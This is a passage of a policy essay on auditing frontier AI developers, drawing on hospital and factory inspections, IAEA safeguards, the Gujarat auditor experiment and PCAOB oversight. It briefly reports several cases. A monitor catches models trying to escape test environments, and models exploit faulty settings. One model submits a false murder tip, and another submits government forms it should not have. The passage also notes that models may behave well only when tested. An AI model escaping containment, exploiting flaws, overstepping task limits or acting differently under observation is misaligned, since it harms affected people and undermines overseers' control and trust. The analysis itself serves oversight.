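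Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study led by Harvard researchers that took advantage of this. The researchers compared older patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, who were admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, either during an inspection week or in the three weeks before or after one. About 245,000 admissions fell in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks.

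Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, and the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. But the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes the researchers found when they shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times.

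The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left. It also didn't come from the things inspectors concentrate on, since hospital infections and the study's other safety measures showed no significant change. The study's explanation is that staff were simply more alert.

People evidently do their jobs better under observation, even the parts that nobody is checking. So an auditor who relies on what staff do during a visit will see a company at its best, and should put more weight on records from the preceding months. The study can't show whether the prospect of a surprise visit improves care all year, because it compared inspection weeks with the weeks around them, and a year-round benefit would have been present in both.

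### Extra inspections of Indian factories

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran a field experiment with an environmental regulator in India to test whether more inspections would greatly improve compliance. They doubled the rate of inspection for a treatment group of industrial plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. The plants complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often.

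The researchers thought the extra visits had little effect because they were poorly targeted. When the regulator's officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst might get ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose. In simulations based on the experiment, the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the researchers' model of how officials and factories behave, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

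There are only a handful of large AI developers, so a regulator can hardly skip the more compliant ones. The lesson applies better inside each company, where auditors who get more time should probably spend most of it on the models, teams and procedures that look worst, with some random checks. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator did not know much about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would cut emissions. An AI auditor who chooses what to check based on the company's own account of its weak spots could have the same problem.

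Factories may also have ignored the extra inspections because they expected no serious penalty. If so, weak deterrence was part of the problem, and frequent audits of AI developers could achieve less than hoped for the same reason.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It bases the frequency of its inspections on how quickly a diversion could become dangerous.

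The danger is that a country could turn diverted material into bomb components. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary estimates how long this would take a country that already has the facilities and has practised the process. The estimates are seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for compounds of these materials, one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors' target time for detecting a diversion should roughly match these estimates, according to a passage from an earlier glossary that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center reproduces.

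From this reasoning the IAEA set goals for timely detection in the older glossary:

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium and similar | 3–12 months | 1 year |

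Even these goals are too loose for the most dangerous material, since a country that already had the material in metal form could finish a weapon weeks before the month was up. In 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals for directly usable material at 85% of facilities and partly met them at another 7%, according to a book chapter from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017). The agency accepts longer detection times in countries where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities exist.

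The IAEA also makes short-notice random inspections. At some plants that make reactor fuel, operators regularly declare the material they hold in an electronic "mailbox" and can't edit the entries afterwards. An inspector then arrives and compares the latest entries with the material at the plant, so the operator has to commit to an account before knowing which part the inspector will check.

This arrangement would work well for AI developers. A company could file a time-stamped entry for each model it puts into use, giving the model file's fingerprint and the name of whoever approved it, and an auditor could choose entries to check at short notice. The state would not need to read the entries, or even hold them in readable form, as long as the company could not change them later.

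The time a violation takes to cause harm could also guide how often to check AI developers, though much less precisely, because nobody has a table of conversion times for AI. A thief with access to a server could copy a model's weights in hours or days, so no audit schedule would be fast enough, and the servers would need continuous monitoring. A missing filter on a public chatbot might cause harm within weeks. If the board has stopped reading safety reports, the harm will probably build up over many months, and an annual check may be enough.

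The delay formula gives a rough test of any such target. If each audit has a 50% chance of finding a lapse and reporting takes four months, audits would have to take place about every six weeks for lapses to be disclosed within six months on average. If reporting took one month, audits could be slightly more than three months apart.

### Continuous monitoring and conclusions that lapse

Continuous monitoring reduces both the interval and the reporting lag to almost nothing for violations that software can recognize. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's models during tests for attempts to escape the test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It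 found no case in which a model broke out of its standard test environment to reach outside resources, but did find faulty settings that models had made use of.

The alert goes to an Anthropic employee, not to an auditor or a regulator. The interval is shorter, but *L* still depends on what the company chooses to disclose. An outside auditor could receive a copy of every alert directly, but that would require a permanent link into some of the company's most sensitive systems. As a less intrusive option, the company could store the alerts in a log it can't alter, and the auditor could read the log every month.

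Monitoring software also produces many false alarms. If it checks a million transcripts a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has to read 1,000 harmless transcripts every day, and will soon read them carelessly. The software also can't tell whether a safety officer thought about the test results before signing. It can record that the officer had the file open for only forty seconds, which would justify asking the officer about the review.

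Monitoring would make it possible to carry out Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit conclusions lapse automatically. If the monitor detected a change in a condition that a conclusion depended on, the conclusion would lapse until someone rechecked it. Without a monitor, the company would have to report the change itself, and it would have an obvious incentive to decide that the change was too small to report.

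Many conclusions might no longer hold by the time they are published. If relevant changes come at random, once every two months on average, the chance that none occurs in the four months between the audit date and the report is about 14%. With a one-month lag, it is about 61%. A conclusion about the precise configuration of a product that changes this often therefore has little value four months later. The proposal works better if auditors attach different conditions to different conclusions. For example, "This filter blocked 98% of the test requests" should lapse when the filter changes, but "no engineer can publish a model without the officer's approval" can stand until somebody alters the release system.

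The Illinois act has no provision for an audit summary to lapse, so a developer can leave last year's favourable summary on its website after replacing every model the auditor tested. An auditor could partly address this without a change in the law by stating in the summary the conditions under which it lapses.

### Incidents that developers discover late

A false police tip in 2026 suggests that a developer can be slow to find its own incidents, even though it has all the logs and can search them whenever it likes.

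On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, where the model filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

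The tip went to spam and seems to have misled nobody, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms on an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

Eighty-one days is still much less than the 10 months an annual audit would take on average to detect a violation, so the case doesn't support leaving detection to auditors. But it does show a weakness in the deadlines for reporting incidents, which start only when the company discovers the incident. A company that seldom searches its logs can take months to find an incident and still comply by reporting it within 72 hours of finding it. The false tip itself would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, since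 it hurt no one.

An annual audit is well suited to showing how long violations go unseen. The auditor can list the year's known incidents with the date each one happened, the date somebody noticed it and the date the company told anyone outside. If incidents typically go unnoticed for 80 days, the company's monitoring is poor, even if it reports them promptly once they are found. The list will leave out incidents that nobody has found, so the true average delay is likely to be longer.

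### Testing before release

All of these checks can find a violation only after it has begun. That is too late to prevent some harms, such as those from downloadable models that the developer cannot recall. One answer is to test models before release and give the state the power to block their release.

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models be regulated like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before they may carry passengers. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

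This was a change from 2024, when Anthropic argued for third-party testing but thought it was not yet clear what standards would be appropriate, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amodei gives reasons for the earlier caution. One, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. Another is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Rules written in 2023 might have forced companies through pointless exercises and missed the real dangers. Amodei thinks the dangers are now concrete enough to write rules for, and the main example is Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, reports that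 the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would bring in well-funded startups with few customers, which the state laws leave out. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

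An independent evaluator would test the developer's most capable models, read the unredacted risk report and publish a review. A government agency could then act if the developer failed to complete or publish a required document or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

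The framework is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A manufacturer has to show that a plane is safe before it can fly commercially. Under the framework, a developer could apparently release a model without anyone's approval if its documents and evaluations were in order, and the agency would need one of the four grounds to intervene. METR's October verdict on Anthropic, for example, was that the risk was probably low but the evidence was weak. An aviation regulator would presumably withhold a certificate on such evidence, but under the framework the release could go ahead because the verdict would not be a finding of significant risk.

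The milder design is partly deliberate. The framework offers legislators a choice of several protections against abuse of the power to block. The agency might have to go to court for any remedy, with provisional orders available for imminent danger. Legislators might also confine it to the four grounds and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could ask for a quick judicial review. Anthropic also says legislators could start with something lighter.

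Amodei's worry about political favouritism is reasonable, because an official who can delay a launch has great power over a company in a fast-moving market. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 one day after Amodei's essay. Whatever its reasons, the federal government can evidently already restrict a model at very short notice, without the limits that Anthropic proposes. That seems to be a reason to prefer a statute with defined grounds over relying on existing powers.

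Other objections are harder to answer. A month of outside testing for each model would take up half of a two-month release cycle, and a developer whose competitors abroad faced no such wait would have some grounds to complain. Trade associations told California legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", so there may be too few competent testers to avoid a queue. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Testing before release also wouldn't cover models that the developer uses only internally, though under the framework the six-monthly report should cover their risks.

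Testing before release also can't replace later audits, since a company can loosen a filter the day after passing. It would help most with dangers that are present at launch and that testers know how to look for. Biological weapons advice is probably the best example. Testers could catch these dangers without waiting for the next annual audit. But the evaluator's opinion could then decide whether a company may sell its most valuable product, which would give the company a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. To address this risk, Anthropic's framework suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random.

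## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois act, a large frontier developer chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different firm the next year. The state and the public want the auditor to report any skipped safety reviews, but the company would usually prefer a clean report, and only the company can renew the contract.

### The hope of repeat business

Despite the act's ban on pay that depends on the audit's results, a harsh report can still put next year's contract at risk. Suppose an auditor normally has a 90% chance of keeping a client each year, and reporting a material deviation cuts that chance to 50% for the coming year only. An auditor who omits the deviation can expect nine more annual audits (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on), while one who reports it can expect five. Reporting therefore costs the auditor an expected four years of fees, even though the fee for the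 current audit doesn't change.

Those percentages are invented, but the incentive is real and doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. An Illinois auditor may have to decide whether one skipped review out of forty is material. A firm that hopes to keep the client may find the arguments for leaving it out of the report slightly more convincing than it should. Brundage and colleagues warn that such bias can be unconscious.

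The usual reply, that auditors depend on their reputations, holds when the client wants to convince someone, such as an investor, because the client then has no reason to pay for a report that nobody believes. But when the law requires an audit, the client has to buy a report whether or not anyone believes it, and may be content with the cheapest one the state will accept.

### The Gujarat experiment

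In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and analysis at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

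In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

| | Usual system | Experimental group |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | the plant | the researchers, at random |
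| Who paid, and how much | the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | a central pool, a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | very few | engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced, typically ten days later |
| Reward for accuracy | none | in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings |

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges take fresh measurements at plants under the usual system, to compare with the auditors' reports. For particulates in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of the plants as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant.

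The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the experimental plants than at the others. So the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

The experimental plants also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

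### Which change deserves the credit

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. A randomly assigned auditor would still cut corners if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling.

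There is some evidence about the separate effects. Reported pollution at the experimental plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus began at every experimental plant at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. Under the usual system, auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate, apparently because they realized they might be checked again.

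The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package but only weak evidence for any one part. A legislature that adopted only random assignment could not count on an 80% drop in false reports. Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, but that four years later officials still reviewed the auditors' reports themselves and had no one repeat the measurements on site. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

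The package would not transfer neatly to AI. Rewarding accuracy would work where a second team can check the auditor's finding, for example by measuring the same chimney ten days later or by confirming that a safety officer approved a release beforehand. It would be much harder to reward an auditor for correctly judging that a deviation was material, because there is no independent measurement to compare the judgment with.

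Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits per plant, though they call the numbers "far from definitive". They also caution that the results might weaken over a longer period, for instance if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### Audits of supply-chain factories

Multinational companies hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009, covering 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The multinational paid for some of the audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others.

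Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5). They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams and teams with at least one woman recorded more violations.

The study was observational, so other differences between the audits could explain part of the gap. The researchers reduced that risk by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for how many times it had already been audited. They had no repeat inspections to show what the auditors missed, but it is hard to think of a reason why a factory would actually have fewer violations in the years when it pays the auditor.

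An 8% gap is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the multinationals nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little chance to look for a lenient auditor. In Gujarat the plants both chose and paid their auditors. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that letting a factory choose its auditor does more harm than having it pay for the audit.

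### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In February 2001, partners at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen discussed their client Enron, an energy company with very unusual finances. They estimated that its fees could reach $100 million a year, judged that the firm could manage the risks, and kept the client, according to Fox News (2015). Enron went bankrupt that December. Andersen had also done extensive consulting for Enron, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) listed whether this work had compromised Andersen's independence as an important question raised by the collapse. Andersen's chief executive dismissed the idea that the money had made the firm less vigilant, according to the magazine CFO. One case can't settle what Andersen would have done for a smaller client, but having a famous name to protect didn't save the firm or Enron's investors.

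Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling their audit clients services such as designing financial systems or valuing assets, and requires the lead partner to hand over each client after five years, as a textbook on Pressbooks explains. It also requires a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, rather than the executives whose accounts the auditor will examine.

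But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly. Congress ordered only a study of the idea, in section 207 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

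### Assignment by a regulator

If a state agency assigned the auditor, the auditor would no longer lose the client by writing a harsh report. In the example above, the auditor's expected loss would fall from four years of fees to zero. Anthropic's policy framework includes a version of this arrangement.

An agency that assigned auditors would need to know which firms were competent, and a bad match would waste months. A developer might object to opening its systems to a firm it had no part in choosing, though the rules could reasonably let it reject one firm because of a conflict of interest or a security concern. An official who disliked a company could send it a hostile auditor, which is a good argument for drawing names at random.

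Randomly assigning auditors every year would be wasteful, since each new auditor has to learn how the company trains, stores and releases its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. Three years seems about right for AI, as long as the agency, not the developer, decides whether the auditor stays.

### A pooled levy

The state could also collect money from all large developers and pay the auditors itself. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run pools and industry-wide levies among the alternatives to having the audited company pay, and think even a small levy could substantially expand AI auditing. For example, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would collect $500,000 from a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million and $20 million from one with $20 billion in revenue.

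The levy must be compulsory, because a company that supplied a third of the money could otherwise threaten to withdraw. Someone also has to set the auditors' fees, and a fee that is too low would lead auditors to invent results, as they did in Gujarat. A careful developer might complain that it was subsidizing audits of its careless competitors. Illinois already charges large developers a fee when they file an annual disclosure statement, so it has a way to collect the money, though the legislature would presumably have to authorize the new charge.

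Paying auditors from a pooled fund doesn't help much if the developer still picks the auditor. The auditor would get the same fee for a lenient report as for a strict one, but would need the developer's favour to get the work.

### Payment by insurers

An insurer that covers an AI developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to hire a strict auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore think payment by insurers, along with payment by regulators, deserves particular attention.

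However, an insurer cares only about the losses it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million and a catastrophe causes $10 billion in damage, the insurer bears 5% of the loss and has too little reason to pay to prevent it. Catastrophes are also rare, so the insurer would have almost no claims data for checking whether audit results predict losses. And insurers compete for customers, so one could attract developers by requiring an easier audit.

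The Illinois act's audit clause doesn't require insurance. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that doesn't cover a risk won't pay anyone to examine it. Insurance would probably work better for ordinary, frequent losses, such as faulty code or leaked customer data, than for the catastrophes the act addresses.

Business customers could also pay for audits. The supply-chain study gives this some support, because auditors recorded more violations when the buyer paid. But a hospital or bank may have little power to insist on an audit, since it has only a few frontier developers to buy from, whereas a multinational can choose among thousands of garment factories.

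### Mandatory rotation

A limit on how long an auditor can keep a client gives the auditor less reason to please that client. With a three-year limit, the harsh report in the example would cost the auditor about nine months of fees in the first year, five months in the second, and nothing in the third. Short and colleagues note that California's greenhouse gas rules require companies to switch emissions verifiers every six years.

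Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, though, and its auditors still falsified readings on a large scale. A firm that has to leave one plant can take its reputation for leniency to the next. Rotation also loses what the outgoing auditor has learned and exposes the developer's secrets to more outsiders. If only three firms are competent to audit frontier developers, each can expect to return to the same client soon.

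Replacing the individual auditors but keeping the firm is cheaper than changing firms. It does less to address the influence of fees, but a new lead auditor may question things the last one had stopped noticing. The 4% gap in the supply-chain study concerned returning individuals, so it supports rotating individuals more directly than changing firms.

### Cooling-off periods

An auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient, and one who recently worked there may be judging friends or their own earlier decisions. A cooling-off period requires a wait between the two jobs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as summarized by the software company SailPoint, an accounting firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit as an employee of the firm during the preceding year.

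Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, but they recognize that strict ones could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. They suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, without leading the audit. For example, a former engineer could explain how a company's training logs work while someone else judged whether the logs showed a breach. This seems a sensible compromise, although a lead auditor who didn't understand the logs could sign off on whatever the engineer concluded.

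Shares cause a similar problem. Many AI experts own shares in the companies where they used to work, and can't easily sell them while those companies are private. The proposal would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require the rest of the team to disclose any they hold.

### Disclosure and limits on fees

Disclosing an auditor's ties to the developer is the least expensive way to address conflicts of interest. A public register could list each auditor's other contracts with the developer, its staff's shareholdings and past jobs, and the share of its income that comes from the developer. Readers could then discount a favourable report from a firm with close ties. But disclosure doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer, and it doesn't give a state official who distrusts a report a way to get a better one.

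Other professions limit the share of a firm's fees that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. There may not be ten large frontier developers, and no single auditor would be hired by all of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. Keeping the usual limit would favour large accounting and consulting firms, which have plenty of other business but are also the most likely to want consulting work from the developer.

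### What Illinois requires

Illinois relies mainly on two bans, one on paying the auditor based on the audit's result and one on financial interests between the developer and the auditor. Its other rules are looser than those for auditors of listed companies.

| | Illinois act | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | the developer | a committee of independent directors |
| Who pays | the developer | the company |
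| Other services from the auditor | no express rule | many barred |
| Time limit | none | five years for the lead partner, none for the firm |
| Moves between auditor and client | no rule | one-year wait for some senior posts |

The ban on financial interests clearly covers shares in the developer, but it may not cover a contract to advise the developer's safety team. The ban applies to the "third party", which normally means the audit firm, so an employee of that firm who owned shares in the developer could apparently work on the audit, or even lead it, if the report disclosed the conflict.

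The Illinois General Assembly required the audit report to disclose the conflicts of "any personnel involved in the audit", but did not expressly require the firm to disclose how much the developer pays it or what other work the developer pays it for. A firm that earned half its income from one developer could therefore comply without disclosing that.

Developers could fix some of this themselves. A board committee could choose the auditor for a fixed three-year term, publish the fee, and promise to buy nothing else from the firm during that time. This would cost very little and would remove much of the auditor's fear of dismissal until the term was nearly over.

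### A small field that depends on access

Independence is harder to arrange in AI than in accounting because so few people and organizations audit AI developers. Most assessment organizations are funded by both philanthropy and payments from developers. Donations don't make an auditor dependent on the company it audits, but a donor may own shares in a developer or want a competitor to win. An auditor that relied on two or three donors could find them as hard to disappoint as a client, so a register of interests should cover grants as well as fees.

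The proposal by Brundage and colleagues shows how small the field is. Its contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could win audit work if the idea spread, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in insurance. This doesn't discredit the proposal, which lists their employers and doesn't recommend any one payment model, but it would be difficult to assemble a comparably expert group with nothing at stake.

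Unlike most audit clients, an AI developer can also grant or refuse early access to its newest models, which researchers who study dangerous AI behaviour want. It can also provide free computing credits, as OpenAI has done for METR. Credits usable only for testing the developer's own model are close to an ordinary audit expense, but credits for unrelated research are more like a gift. It is unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests covers this second kind.

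Under a central pool, the state would choose and pay the auditor, but a developer could still respond to a critical report by denying the auditor access for other research. The Illinois act entitles the auditor to materials that are reasonably necessary for the audit, but not to an unreleased model for a separate study.

The pressure on auditors to go easy on developers doesn't always work. METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate in October 2026 while relying on Anthropic for access, and Apollo publicly accused OpenAI of narrowing its assessment. Both organizations' reputations depend on candour, and the attention on AI safety that autumn would have made retaliation embarrassing. A little-known firm doing its third routine audit would have less protection.

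One solution would be to bar firms that carry out compulsory audits from accepting voluntary access, credits or grants from the developers they audit. At present that would exclude some of the organizations that know frontier models best. Until there are more auditors, it might be better to let these organizations work as subcontractors on technical questions, under a lead auditor that seeks nothing from the developer beyond the records needed for the audit.

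## Private auditors under public supervision

Auditors in Gujarat became much more accurate once engineering colleges began repeating some of their readings. Someone could similarly check an auditor of AI developers by re-examining the evidence behind its report, but the Illinois act gives nobody that job. Private firms and the state can divide the work of auditing in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who inspects the developer | Who checks the inspector | Where it tends to break |
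|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors under a public board | the board | audit firms that the company hires | the board's own inspectors | the board loses money, staff or political support |
| Regulatory market | the government sets goals, private regulators write the rules | licensed private regulators that compete for clients | the government, which can withdraw licences | regulators compete on leniency, and nobody can measure results |
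| Public testing | a public body | government scientists | legislators and courts | too few experts, and developers that refuse access |

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. The case for this is mostly practical, since a private firm can hire quickly and offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, while a public body has legal powers and no clients to please.

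### How the PCAOB checks financial auditors

The best-known public board of this kind is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

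The board's inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. The most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means that the auditor signed without enough appropriate evidence, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Similarly, an AI auditor might declare that the safety officer had approved every release on time after looking only at dates the officer typed. Even if the declaration were true, the auditor would have had no good way of knowing.

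In 2025, PCAOB inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms and found Part I.A deficiencies in 23% of the audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

| Firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton in the US | 26% | 13% |
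| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These percentages probably overstate how common bad audits are, because the board chooses many of the audits it inspects based on risk. Even so, inspectors found serious gaps in nearly a quarter of the audits they examined, more than twenty years after public supervision began. Audits of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025 and more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

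Accountants do this work under detailed standards that they have had decades to learn. The first AI auditors will have no settled standards, so their early reports are likely to contain more gaps of this kind, which nobody will discover unless someone inspects the auditors' work.

### When the supervisor weakens

The deficiency rate depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as on how good the auditors are. For the Big Four, it was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It then fell to 20% and 8% over the next two years. Audit quality at four such large firms is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

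In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the Big Four's latest deficiency rate. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. EY's rate fell from 37% in the 2023 inspections to 28% and then 5%. A firm has 30 days to object to a draft of its inspection report, and the board can then change the findings. Afterwards the firm can ask the SEC for a review. This whole process is secret. Kramer noticed that the board dated the four firms' previous reports on the same day but spread the latest ones over nine weeks, and he suspects that it removed some of its staff's findings.

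Kramer admits that this is speculation. The calculation that the Big Four's improvement had only a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random is also inconclusive, since inspectors may have chosen different kinds of audits. The sharp fall at smaller US firms is also slight evidence against the idea that the board was protecting the most powerful firms. But BDO and Grant Thornton still had rates of 34% and 33% (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*), so the six largest firms did not all benefit equally from whatever happened.

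There is better evidence that the PCAOB became weaker in other respects. After it survived an attempt to abolish it, its budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members. The compulsory fee that listed companies and brokers pay to fund the board fell by 18.4% to $306 million, so compulsory fees don't protect a supervisor from the politicians who set its budget.

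Regulators also punished auditors less. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five afterwards. The board imposed $17.3 million of the year's $17.6 million in fines before she left. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025* that the SEC's own cases also declined.

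The board has a sanction that takes fewer resources and might suit AI auditors well. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published such criticisms from two earlier reports. An AI audit firm would have a strong reason to fix its methods within the year, because developers and state officials would read any published criticisms.

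Inspections also lose much of their value if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will open. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and used confidential lists of the audits due for inspection to tidy up its working papers, and the SEC fined it $50 million in 2019. A supervisor of AI auditors could avoid this problem by inspecting every audit, since there may be only about ten a year, one for each large frontier developer. It would need a few people who understand both auditing and frontier models. With so few audits, a single bad one would move the deficiency rate by ten percentage points, so the supervisor would do better to publish its findings on each audit.

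### Licensed regulators that compete for clients

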